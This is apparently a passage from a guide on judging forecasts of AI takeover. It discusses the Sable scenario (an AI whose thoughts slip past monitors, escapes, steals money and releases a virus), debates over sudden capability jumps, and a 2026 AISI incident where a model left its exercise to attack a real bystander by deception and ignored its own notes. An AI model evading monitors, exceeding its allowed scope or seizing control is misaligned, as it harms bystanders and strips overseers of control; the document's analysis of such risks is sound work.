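Yudkowsky and Soares had a harder choice, because they expect superintelligence and strange technology. They put a story in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company called Galvanic sets its new AI, Sable, to work on difficult mathematics for sixteen hours, using 200,000 chips. Sable's thoughts drift into a form that the company's alarms don't detect, and it starts to plan. Copies of it escape, steal cryptocurrency, rent computers and recruit people, including some who think Sable is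 their boyfriend. It then releases a virus that feels like a mild cold and gives people cancer a month later. To find cures and replace sick workers, people hand over computing power and much of the economy. Sable becomes a full superintelligence only after that.

*Why did you pick this setup?* says that the story is not what its authors expect to happen. They expect the real future to be full of messy details, each of which would "strain credulity" in a story. They imagine going back to 1925 and describing modern life to people, most of whom had never driven a car, listened to a radio or seen a refrigerator. Explaining social media or widespread obesity would mean changing the listener's whole picture of the world. They conclude that their own story is "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

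They also slowed the story down. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, another page of the book's online supplement, they say that Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have skipped a whole chapter and gone straight to superintelligence. They consider this entirely possible but thought that such a fast story would feel less believable. Real events don't have to feel believable. They point out that xAI launched a pornographic anime companion for its chatbot Grok and won a US Defense Department contract while Grok's most advanced version was still calling itself Adolf Hitler. They think readers wouldn't have believed this if they had written it about Sable.

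The future will probably contain something that would sound ridiculous today, but this doesn't make any particular ridiculous story likely. A traveller can be fairly sure that something odd will happen on a long trip without being able to predict what. So a debater can fairly tell an audience to expect surprises, but she can't use the strangeness of her favourite route to takeover as evidence for it.

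The strange technology comes back at the end of the book's story, where a superintelligence uses tiny molecular machines, takes hydrogen out of stars and boils the oceans to cool its equipment. Another supplement page, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, calls this the authors' "actual best guess" about what is physically possible. This order is sensible because people have already lost by the time the machines appear, so a reader who doesn't believe in the machines can still follow how the takeover happened.

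Even so, not everyone found the ordinary part of the story ordinary. Scott Alexander, who had worked on *AI 2027*, complained in his Astral Codex Ten review that it reads like "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi" and that every twist gives readers another chance to find it crazy. He suspects the authors were still answering critics from around 2005, who thought nobody would be foolish enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet or let it near a factory. Writers then needed clever hacks to explain how the AI got out. Alexander thinks investors will now compete to build factories for it, and that the duller story is also more believable. A debater should therefore check what her audience currently finds ordinary, because an example that seemed modest ten years ago may now seem far-fetched.

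### Retelling it with today's AI

In March 2026 AI in Context, a YouTube channel owned by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, made the story even tamer. Its makers wanted to present the book's whole argument for the first time. According to 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), the host, Aric Floyd, interviewed Soares for five hours, and the video also includes critics.

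*Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the changes a channel made when it adapted the book's scenario into a video. In the book, Sable thinks in long strings of numbers and works as one enormous mind spread across all its chips. In the video, it thinks in words, as current models do, and runs as many separate copies. The book's Sable influences its own training by repeating thoughts that it wants later versions to have, while the video's Sable retrains itself directly. The channel says it made such changes to fit the story into 40 minutes and to keep it close to existing AI. It didn't think the book's version was unrealistic, but it wanted to show that more capable versions of today's technology might be dangerous enough without a big breakthrough in design.

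This is a better reason to choose an ordinary route than wanting to sound reasonable. If the danger remains after the speaker removes three unproven inventions, her forecast doesn't need them. The retelling shows this only in part, because it leaves the AI's goals and its ability to outwit everybody mostly unchanged.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the tamer version persuades more people. In the comments on the makers' announcement, Messinger and Floyd (2026), *New Video*, one viewer asked whether they had tested the script on an audience and thought it might be too technical for the general public. Another didn't understand how Sable stopped its competitors or why it acted as it did at the end. Removing strange technology made the story more familiar but didn't make Sable's motives clearer.

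### Does Sable still need a sudden jump?

In *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the supposedly modest story still has an incredible premise. Though she worries about AI herself, she thought the story relied on AI improving very suddenly from below human ability to far above it, which the book mentions in two sentences and never defends. She also rejected the view that any book that alarms people about AI is welcome whatever its details, because different stories call for different policies. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban anyone from owning more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier thought this proposal followed from very specific beliefs, including that the danger will come from a single AI that no other system can watch or resist.

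Max Harms of MIRI replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (Harms, 2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote about an AI that can't improve itself much until people have lost control. They did so to show that their argument doesn't need an explosion of self-improvement. He thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome even if progress is fairly slow. He also rejects the idea that gradual progress gives people more than one try. If astronomers spotted a deadly asteroid late, people might have only one chance to deflect it, even with the help of everything they had learned from earlier spacecraft.

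In the discussion under his post, Clara Collier conceded that she had put her objection too strongly. She argued instead that the story needs a big difference between Sable and earlier AIs, even if it doesn't need an explosion. In the story, Galvanic leaves Sable running overnight, and "a new sort of mind begins to think". By morning it can change its own training, get round its safeguards and plan an escape. Collier asked why the lessons learned from earlier models wouldn't help to contain Sable if it is only a stronger version of them.

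One commenter answered Collier that much less changes overnight than she had said. In the book, models had been thinking about how to avoid retraining since 2024. Galvanic's engineers gave Sable its wordless way of thinking, and the other advances are about as large as those between recent generations of real models. Collier replied that thinking about how to avoid retraining is different from succeeding at it, and that no earlier model in the book succeeds.

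Another commenter granted that Sable's new way of thinking is a sudden jump, since it makes Sable more capable and defeats the monitoring at the same moment. But the monitoring could fail without a sudden jump. For example, a humourless supervisor might monitor an earnest AI by reading its thoughts. If the AI learns sarcasm, the supervisor will start to misread it, even though the AI has hardly become more capable.

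The sarcasm example is the best reply to Collier, because it replaces a large, unexplained leap with a small change that anyone can picture. It doesn't fully answer her, because people might notice the misreadings while the AI was still weak and build a better supervisor, which is the kind of learning she has in mind. The takeover story works only if the monitoring fails when the AI is already strong enough to win. That might happen, but the argument doesn't show that it must. Collier objects to the claim that disaster is certain, and says she would accept a book arguing that the chance of it is unacceptably high.

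### What the ordinary route costs

Leaving out a route because it sounds incredible can mislead the audience even when the speaker means well, because they end up judging a different route from the one he expects. In the 1925 example, suppose a forecaster foresees social media but wants the listener to believe him. He could say that newspapers will become so cheap and plentiful that people will spend hours a day reading gossip about strangers. The listener might accept this, and he would be right about the hours and the gossip, but if he acted on it, he would regulate newspapers rather than social media.

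A critic can also win the debate without addressing the speaker's real reasons. Suppose she argues from Karnofsky's numbers, and the critic shows that governments could find and shut down any large group of rogue computers. Her own estimate may hardly change, because she was always more worried about machines that don't need many computers. But the audience doesn't know that, so they will think he has refuted the forecast.

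If she then brings up the machines, she'll seem to be making it up as she goes along. Readers already suspect Yudkowsky and Soares of this. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes a complaint that their defenders keep switching between saying that something is true and saying that it would be true even if AI improved gradually. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* makes a related criticism. Their book adopts a broader view, closer to that of mainstream researchers, but to this reviewer they still sound as though they are reasoning from their older view, which involved a fairly sudden leap. If that's right, the arguments in the book aren't the ones that made them so confident.

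Having several arguments isn't dishonest, but producing a new one only after the last has failed looks evasive. A speaker who mentions the other route in her opening remarks can return to it later without surprising anyone.

### A test of candour

A speaker may leave out a route to takeover if little of her own belief rests on it. To check, she can estimate the probability of a takeover, then estimate it again assuming the omitted route is impossible. If her estimate falls from 20% to 18%, the omission is harmless. But if it falls to 4%, the omission is misleading, because she is asking the audience to accept a 20% risk while giving them an argument for only 4%.

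A speaker's prediction of AI takeover depends on a particular route to the extent that her estimate falls when that route is ruled out. This is different from how likely she thinks the AI is to use the route. She may expect an AI to use molecular machines and yet think it would nearly always succeed without them. Similarly, a commuter who takes the train nine days out of ten may still be almost certain to get to work when the trains stop running, because there's a bus.

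The table shows two speakers who give the same overall figure for different reasons. For simplicity, it treats the success of the two routes as independent once an AI tries to take over.

| | First speaker | Second speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a capable AI tries to take over | 25% | 25% |
| If it tries, chance that ordinary routes would work | 72% | 16% |
| If it tries, chance that molecular machines would work | 29% | 76% |
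| Chance of takeover | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of takeover if the machines are impossible | 18% | 4% |

For the first speaker, the chance that both kinds of route fail is 0.28 × 0.71, or about 20%, so an AI that tries to take over has about an 80% chance of succeeding. With a 25% chance that an AI tries, the chance of takeover is about 20%. An audience that hears only the ordinary argument hears nearly all of the first speaker's case but very little of the second's.

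It's easy to cheat on this test without meaning to. Someone who has already decided not to mention the machines will want to believe she doesn't need them. She should write down her numbers before planning the speech, then ask a sceptical friend to question the 72%. If she can't say which ordinary routes it comes from, she probably worked backwards from the answer she wanted.

The test also applies to premises such as Collier's sudden jump. Suppose someone puts the risk at 95% but would lower it to 60% on learning that AI will improve gradually. Harms would be right that catastrophe is still the most likely outcome, and Collier would be right that the near-certainty came from the jump. The 60% figure is enough for a listener who only wants to know whether to worry, but one choosing between a worldwide ban and more safety research also needs to know that the jump accounts for the other 35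 points, because it would leave safety research less time to work.

For the same reason, the speaker should check whether dropping a route would change her recommendations as well as her estimate. If she wants governments to screen protein orders because of molecular machines, she has to tell them about the machines, even if her estimate would fall by only two points without them. Otherwise they can't judge whether the screening is worth its cost.

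A critic can fail the test too. Suppose he argues in public that talk of takeover distracts people from the harm AI does now, but he really dismisses takeover because he thinks machines will never match human intelligence. If he would raise his estimate of the risk from 1% to 30% on learning that they will, he should be making the argument about machine intelligence instead.

### What the speaker could say

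The second speaker has no honest way to use the ordinary argument alone. She can defend the machines, with all the chemistry that involves, or ask her audience to accept only a 4% risk, which may be quite enough to justify some precautions. The first speaker can begin with the ordinary route and spend a few sentences on the other:

> I think there's about a 20% chance that AI systems take control away from people this century. The route I can explain best starts with companies giving them more and more work, because they're cheap and good at it. Those systems may have goals we didn't intend and can't detect, and one day they may run so much of our research, money and computer security that they can stop us from taking it back. I'm not at all sure they'll have such goals, and I'd put the chance that they try something like this at one in four. I also think a very advanced AI might instead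 take control by designing microscopic machines that copy themselves. Many chemists think that's fantasy, and I'm not asking you to believe it today. If somebody proved it impossible, I'd go from 20% to about 18%. If you convinced me that we could always take the work back, and that no other ordinary route would succeed, I'd go down to about 7%. So you'd be more likely to change my mind by arguing about those ordinary routes, or about why an AI would try in the first place.

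## Finding the parts of the forecast that can be checked early

Two engineers inspect a new dam while its reservoir is half full. Both expect it to hold at this level, but one thinks it will burst when the reservoir fills, because the clay underneath is weak. Filling the reservoir to find out would be dangerous, and another month without a failure won't show who is right, since both engineers predicted that. But anyone can drill out some of the clay and test whether it is weak.

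People can do much the same with a forecast of AI takeover by listing its premises, working out what each one implies about existing AI systems, and writing down what somebody who rejects the premise would expect instead. For example, if AI has goals its makers did not intend, current systems should sometimes misbehave, but a sceptic who thinks of AI as ordinary buggy software expects that too. A more useful prediction is that the misbehaviour will persist after developers train against it, even in systems that haven't detected that they are being tested, because the sceptic expects it to fade, as bugs do when people fix them.

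Evidence about a premise changes the forecast that depends on it, so people can learn something about takeover without risking one. Suppose a judge gives the premise about goals a 40% chance, and thinks takeover has a 50% chance if the premise is true and no chance if it's false. Her estimate of takeover is then 20%. That estimate would rise to 25% if a test raised her probability for the premise to 50%, and fall to 5% if the test lowered it to 10%.

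### Ngo asks for predictions

In a written conversation in late 2021, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether, around 2008 to 2015, he had made any predictions about what AI would be able to do before it matched general human intelligence. "Not especially that come to mind," Yudkowsky answered. He said he could only rarely predict such things from his model of the future.

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, had expected language models to improve a great deal as developers made them bigger. Yudkowsky did accept that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was some evidence for Amodei's view, because Amodei had said something like it beforehand.

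Ngo then suggested a test in which people of low intelligence, at about the tenth percentile, would spend a month with an economics textbook and have their answers to simple questions compared with GPT-3's. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from textbooks. He thought a fair comparison would have people read a thousand online arguments about inflation and practise writing more of them. He also thought a system could repeat economics convincingly without being able to do science. Ngo pointed out that even well-reviewed papers written by AI wouldn't count against Yudkowsky's view, because Yudkowsky had little trust in reviewers. Ngo found this position reasonable but said it made it harder to find a test whose result they would predict differently.

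Yudkowsky and Ngo did record a few expectations. Yudkowsky was "pretty sure" that GPT-4 would not start producing sensible and correct science papers, and he mostly doubted that GPT-5 would, if it was GPT-3 with more layers and more training. He would be surprised if somebody got good science out of what he called shallow thinking within five years, but he couldn't rule it out. Ngo predicted that mathematics would turn out to be like Go, a game AI had mastered without deep thought. Yudkowsky also suspected that mathematics was shallower than science.

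Five years later, AI's success in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, favours neither of them, because both had expected mathematics to be easier for AI than inventing new technology. Yudkowsky's prediction about science is harder to score, partly because today's models are not simply enlarged versions of GPT-3. He also said that if a shallow system began doing good science, he would ask whether it had picked up deep thinking along the way. The two never agreed how to measure depth, so nobody can show that he was wrong. To make the prediction testable, they would have needed to name a task, a date and a judge.

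### Christiano asks for bets

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, also took the danger seriously but expected AI to transform the world more gradually than Yudkowsky did. He offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose. Yudkowsky replied that they probably agreed about the next few years, since both would extend the same trends. He expected business as usual until the world suddenly started to end, while he took Christiano to be predicting smooth growth all the way to the end.

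Christiano accepted that this might be true, but said that if so, Yudkowsky shouldn't come back in five years and point out how closely the world matched his description. Christiano also doubted that they really agreed, because Yudkowsky often cited past surprises, such as AI's victory at Go, as evidence that trends break. Someone who thinks trends often break should give any particular trend a lower chance of continuing. Yudkowsky answered that once something has happened, people can always find some measure that rose smoothly, but they can't tell beforehand which measure it will be. Christiano thought this also implied a prediction. If they picked a list of measures in advance, Christiano should expect more of them to rise smoothly than Yudkowsky did.

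He also suggested how to score the results. Suppose they found five possible surprises, independent of one another, and Yudkowsky gave each a 20% chance while Christiano gave each 5%. The chance that none of them happens is 0.8⁵, or 33%, by Yudkowsky's figures and 0.95⁵, or 77%, by Christiano's. The likelihood ratio would be about 2.4 in Christiano's favour if none happened, and about 2 in Yudkowsky's if exactly one did. Five such questions could therefore roughly double a judge's odds in favour of either forecaster.

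Christiano and Yudkowsky never assembled a batch like that, partly because each thought the other should name the topics. They traded guesses about romantic chatbots, self-driving cars and machine translation, and found one clear disagreement, about the mathematics olympiad. They also differed about economic growth. Christiano expected AI to greatly increase growth before the most dangerous systems arrived, while Yudkowsky expected little increase because he thought regulation would keep AI out of work such as building houses and practising medicine.

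Economic growth is good to bet on because governments publish the figures. But a win for either man would mainly have helped a judge decide whether to expect a sudden takeover or a gradual one. Someone who doubts that a takeover will happen at all needs a bet between someone who expects one and someone who doesn't.

### What shared predictions excuse

An observation that both sides thought equally likely has a likelihood ratio of 1, as in the example of the slow-starting car. If Yudkowsky and Christiano had given the same probability to continued growth in AI spending, neither growth nor a slump would have changed a judge's odds on which of them was right.

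This answers one common criticism of Yudkowsky. A doctor who warns a young smoker about lung disease at sixty doesn't have to predict anything unusual about his thirties, and a decade of good health is only weak evidence against her warning. Similarly, someone can have good reasons to expect a takeover without being especially good at forecasting next year's chatbots.

But the doctor can't count the smoker's healthy thirties as evidence for her theory either. If events so far were equally likely on both views, they can't be the reason anyone is 95% sure of a takeover. That confidence has to come from the arguments or from evidence about something else. The doctor has plenty of other evidence, because she knows what happened to earlier smokers and can examine this one's lungs. Forecasters of takeover have no earlier cases, so it is more important for them to examine existing AI systems.

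Christiano argued that his view of advanced AI rested on beliefs that also helped him forecast the near term, so a good forecasting record should count in its favor, while Yudkowsky's view couldn't earn support that way if it had no bearing on near-term questions. This is fair but limited, because a good record would show that Christiano understood the AI of the 2020s, and he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the same trends would still hold as advanced AI got closer.

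### The charge of unfalsifiability

In November 2025, Barnett and two other founders of the AI company Mechanize made a broader complaint against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They ask for a theory of how training shapes an AI's motives that also makes testable predictions about weaker systems. They call a theory that makes predictions only about superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as proof. Their objection is more careful than Andreessen's view that untestable claims aren't science.

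Barnett and colleagues also think the existing evidence counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's view. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations its training never covered, and they rarely catch it plotting against anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares list several kinds of misconduct as signs of "alien drives", including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and excessive flattery. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are all recognisably human. That matters less than they suggest because, as one reader pointed out, a single human with superhuman intelligence might be dangerous too.

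Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a co-worker who brings in home-made cookies means to poison the office. But the cookies are also weak evidence about his motives, since a poisoner would bring them too. People eat them because they know from long experience that very few co-workers are poisoners, and nobody has comparable experience with superintelligent AI.

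There is also some tension in the critique, because a theory can't be unfalsifiable if millions of peaceful conversations count against it. The stronger complaint is about how the theory's defenders respond to evidence. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models or how easily developers would get such capable systems to act friendly, then maintained that their theory had always been compatible with both.

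Someone can still consistently treat bad behaviour as strong evidence for the takeover forecast and good behaviour as weak evidence against it. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of misbehaving seriously in some test if the forecast is right and a 1% chance if it's wrong. Misbehaviour then has a likelihood ratio of 5 and would raise an estimate of 20% to about 56%. Good behaviour has a ratio of 95 to 99 and would lower the estimate only to about 19%. But anyone who raises their estimate when an AI misbehaves has to lower it at least a little when one behaves well, and these small reductions should add up over a long run of independent good results.

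In the comments, one defender of the theory replied that a logical argument doesn't need experiments. He thought that if people can already describe how an AI could deceive its trainers, they should worry that a later AI will do it, even if current ones can't. That is a good reason to look for this kind of deception, but it doesn't show how likely it is. That depends on what training does to an AI, which people can study.

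### When a test is too safe

Yudkowsky and Soares make a better reply, that an AI that can't yet win is in a different position from one that can. The same point is behind MIRI's comparison of safe tests to a board game. In a fuller version, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone testing a co-worker called Bob as the pretend dictator of a town before giving him a country. Bob may behave very well, but only because his neighbours are watching and can throw him out.

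The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. AISI called its early results encouraging but warned that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when they were confident of success, and that its method might miss this.

In response to the story about Bob, an AI researcher argued that there would be many Bobs. The first would do an intern's work, later ones would manage teams, and one might eventually become the real mayor of a town and then govern a province. For the story to end in disaster without warning, every Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly, even though none of them did anything else perfectly. The researcher thought this very unlikely. He expected people to see increasingly large failures along the way,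 though he allowed that they might explain them away.

Others in the discussion thought the failures might not help enough. A company under pressure to release a model may find a partial fix that makes the misconduct rarer and harder to detect, then build a stronger model. And even if people improve their monitoring after every failure, they can't test it against an AI capable of taking over until one exists. If the monitoring fails then, they can't try again. But an AI with perhaps a 10% chance of success might try to take over anyway if it expected a stronger AI to replace it, which would give people a warning.

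The researcher also asked what evidence from current AI would change his opponents' expectations. One of them gave a clearer answer than most people in this debate do. He said he would be more hopeful if models passed almost all the safety tests within their abilities, and didn't merely appear to pass, or if researchers completely understood how GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019, works. He said neither would probably change his overall view.

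The difference between a safe test and the real case matters more for some premises than for others. An AI might behave well in a test only because it had no chance of taking over, so good behaviour is weak evidence about its goals. It might also fail on purpose to hide an ability. But it can't fake the ability to break into a well-defended network, so success in a hacking test is strong evidence of that ability, whatever the AI's motives.

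### "Invisible to science?"

If experiments are either dangerous or misleading, perhaps theorists could use a mathematical model instead. In *Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) asked what such a model would need. They considered the claim that virtually any goal will lead to human extinction if an AI pursues it to the extreme, and set aside whether the claim was true.

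They explain their method with an example about a rocket. Alice says her rocket will reach the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because it points at where the Moon is now and the Moon will have moved before it arrives. Alice and Bob can test his argument with a very crude model of space, as long as the Moon moves in it. An inaccurate model can still be useful if it includes whatever the argument depends on.

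For the argument about extinction, they list five requirements:

1. Somebody must have tried to make the model resemble reality.
2. It can't treat things people care about, such as happiness or harm, as simple built-in labels. A model in which the AI has one button for "help" and another for "harm" is no use.
3. The AI must be able to change or dismantle almost anything.
4. Human extinction must be a possible outcome.
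5. The AI must have some way round the restrictions that people place on it.

They illustrate the last requirement with a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. It might persuade somebody to act for it, build a second robot without that instruction, or rub out the chalk.

To prove anything about such a model, experts would also have to work out the AI's best strategy. They can do that for some simple games, but those games leave out most of what the argument depends on. Nobody can do it for the real world. Each requirement makes a model more complicated, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model rich enough to be informative may be too complex to study rigorously. The alternative is to experiment on increasingly powerful AI, which may be dangerous. They conclude that existing scientific methods might be unable to establish whether the risk of extinction from AI is real.

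Kovarik and colleagues present this as a possibility and don't prove that no suitable model exists. Even if none exists, a simulation that is too complicated for a proof can still be useful for experiments, and a judge doesn't need a proof to move an estimate from 20% to 30% or 10%. They also hope that researchers can split the question into smaller ones and study each with a manageable model.

### The AISI incident

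A test that went wrong in July 2026 bears on one of the premises. AISI was giving AI systems hacking exercises to find out what they could do, and had deliberately given them access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 went outside its exercise and used deception to try to attack a real person who had nothing to do with it. AISI found that the attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

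AISI researchers then recreated the situation in a simulation, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They gave the model increasing amounts of information showing that its target was a real and uninvolved person. As the information increased, the model became more likely to say, when questioned separately, that an attack would harm somebody, but it attacked just as often. In 3 of 25 runs, it attacked even though its working notes contained an explicit instruction not to.

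The model often claimed that its target was simulated but gave reasons that didn't support the claim. All the invalid reasons the researchers found favoured carrying on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the assigned task. They suggest that training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them complete their work, but say their evidence for this is indirect.

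Some other models behaved similarly. The researchers ran eight of them through 100 simulated exercises and recorded how often each tried to attack an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four in 1% or fewer.

This evidence bears mainly on the premise that AI has goals its makers did not intend, since Anthropic presumably didn't want a model that would attack a bystander to complete an exercise. The evidence also gives some support to the claim that capable systems will keep working around obstacles. It bears much less on whether an AI would try to take control of humanity, because the model was apparently trying to finish a task that people had set. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that control is useful for finishing almost any task. That may be so, but trying to gain improper access during an exercise is far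 less extreme than trying to rule the world.

Some readings of the incident are less alarming. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had provided internet access and removed safeguards. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sees a lack of monitoring as the common failure in this and similar incidents. These accounts explain how the model was able to reach real people, but not why it continued in simulation after learning that its target was real.

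The incident fits some versions of the takeover forecast better than others. An AI hiding hostile goals until it could win would have had good reason to behave well during a government test. Clumsy misconduct seems more typical of an AI strongly driven to finish its task than of one with a long-term plan.

### Have newer models improved?

A sceptic who expects developers to train such conduct away can point to Anthropic's later models. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver an attack in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. In an earlier analysis of cheating in its hacking tests, AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, but more capable models didn't clearly do so more often. It concluded that training has a large effect. This is evidence against the idea that misconduct inevitably grows with ability.

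Järviniemi and colleagues offer some evidence on the other side. The rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, the reasons in their recorded reasoning were mostly practical obstacles, while the other models' reasons were mostly the harm or the limits of the exercise. A model that stops only because it is stuck may go further once it becomes more capable.

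Anthropic's newer models may also have low rates because they spotted the test. They were much more likely than Mythos 5 to recognise that somebody was testing their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models have better goals or are better at spotting a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

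Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's recorded reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated, so it might have behaved differently if it had believed real people were involved. But Mythos 5 had wrongly concluded that a real person was simulated. The researchers recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when a model says that nothing is real.

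The best test of the premise would be to train a model against this conduct and then watch it in situations that it can't distinguish from real work. The estimate should fall noticeably if the conduct disappeared, and rise if it persisted through several rounds of training. Nobody has yet produced a clear result either way.

### Working the update

Suppose a judge gave the takeover forecast a 20% probability before the incident. She thinks that somebody would have seen conduct like this by late 2026 with 90% probability if the forecast is right, and with 60% probability if it is wrong. The second figure is high because people who expect no takeover can also expect hurried companies to release unreliable systems. The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, so the incident should raise her odds from 1:4 to 1.5:4, which is a probability of about 27%.

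That is a real change, but much smaller than the headlines might suggest. The result also depends mostly on the sceptic's figure:

| Chance of such conduct if the forecast is wrong | Likelihood ratio | New estimate, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.06 | 21% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 53% |

A debater who wants the bottom row has to show that informed sceptics had thought such conduct unlikely. Describing how shocking the incident was isn't enough. A sceptic who wants the top row should be able to name another sceptic who expected such conduct beforehand. People easily feel they expected a result once they know it, which is why Christiano wanted Yudkowsky's predictions in writing.

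The judge should also avoid counting the same evidence several times. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have disclosed incidents in which their AI systems acted against real targets. If she multiplied her odds by 1.5 for each of four incidents, her estimate would rise from 20% to 56%. But companies train their models in similar ways, and several of the incidents happened during similar hacking tests, so after she learns of one, the others are less surprising on either view. Together, the four should raise her estimate more than one incident would, but to well below 56%.

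### A list of things to check

Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models beat the most difficult simulated network AISI had built. This is good evidence of hacking ability, but the network had no active defenders, so it doesn't show that an AI could beat people who were fighting back.

The other finding concerns monitoring. Anthropic has described separate incidents in which it told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, when a mistake had connected Claude to the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitoring system probably wouldn't have flagged one of these incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A monitor that relies on an AI's own account of its actions can fail even if the AI isn't trying to fool it.

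The table applies the same method to the main premises. An entry in the second or third column is useful only if the two sides give it different probabilities beforehand, so they should agree on the list before either looks at the results.

| Premise | What would count for it | What would count against it | What people had seen by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People will build superintelligence | AI overtakes the best experts in one field after another, including fields that need experiments | Progress stalls for years despite heavy spending | AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis; its record in laboratory science is weaker |
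| AI will pursue goals persistently | Systems on long tasks keep looking for ways round limits that people set | Equally capable systems reliably stop at those limits | Mythos 5 often carried on; several other models usually stopped |
| Its goals will differ from what its makers intended | Misconduct survives repeated training in models that don't recognise the test | Misconduct disappears under the same conditions | Six of eight models sometimes attempted an attack on an outsider; newer Claude models rarely or never did, for reasons that remain unclear |
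| It will seek control over people and resources | Systems gather money, access or copies of themselves well beyond what a task needs | Systems that break rules do so only to finish a task, and then stop | The AISI incident looks like an attempt to finish a task |
| It will be able to take control | AI defeats alert defenders who have comparable AI | Such defenders keep winning as AI improves | AI beat AISI's hardest simulated network, which had no active defenders |
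| People won't notice and correct the problem in time | Monitors miss serious misconduct, and each generation is harder to monitor | Monitors catch it early, and the fixes still work in stronger models | AISI detected its incident; Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar one |

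## Deciding how far to accept a forecast that stays unchecked

Tests on current AI leave much of the takeover forecast unchecked, and most people who need an opinion about it will never read the tests. They can still ask how often the forecasters have been right about other questions. They also have to decide what to do about the forecast, which depends on more than whether they believe it.

### The 2022 tournament

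The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, tried to put numbers on the danger. Its participants were 89 experts on various threats to humanity and 80 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years or so ahead. They wrote down their forecasts and reasons, then revised both in teams over four stages. The institute offered money for accuracy and for reasons that helped other people forecast better. It couldn't wait until 2100 to see who was right, so for distant dates it rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, a method it calls reciprocal scoring.

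A summary by the institute and Rose Hadshar gives the median answers about AI:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

Both questions are about mass death, so neither answer includes a takeover that leaves people alive.

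*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants in the tournament changed their minds over months of discussion, even among the most active, although the institute was paying them to persuade each other. Some participants later blamed the format. One knew most teammates only by anonymous usernames and usually waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The tournament is therefore good evidence that slow written comments don't settle this disagreement, but weaker evidence that nothing would.

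Both medians warrant caution. Only 29 AI experts answered the question about extinction. Of all the experts, 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The wording of the question may also have affected the estimates. In a separate survey by the institute, members of the public gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. A person who thinks something is very unlikely may write "1%" when asked for a percentage and "one in a million" when asked for odds. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities, but hadn't tested this.

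The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, a skill measured by reciprocal scoring, gave lower estimates of the risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth on this measure put the probability of extinction at 0.24%. This supports the sceptics only to the extent that people who predict other forecasters well also predict events well. The superforecasters' lead in reciprocal scoring came from predicting each other, which may have been easier because they are a small group who had often discussed such questions.

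### Scoring a forecast that came due

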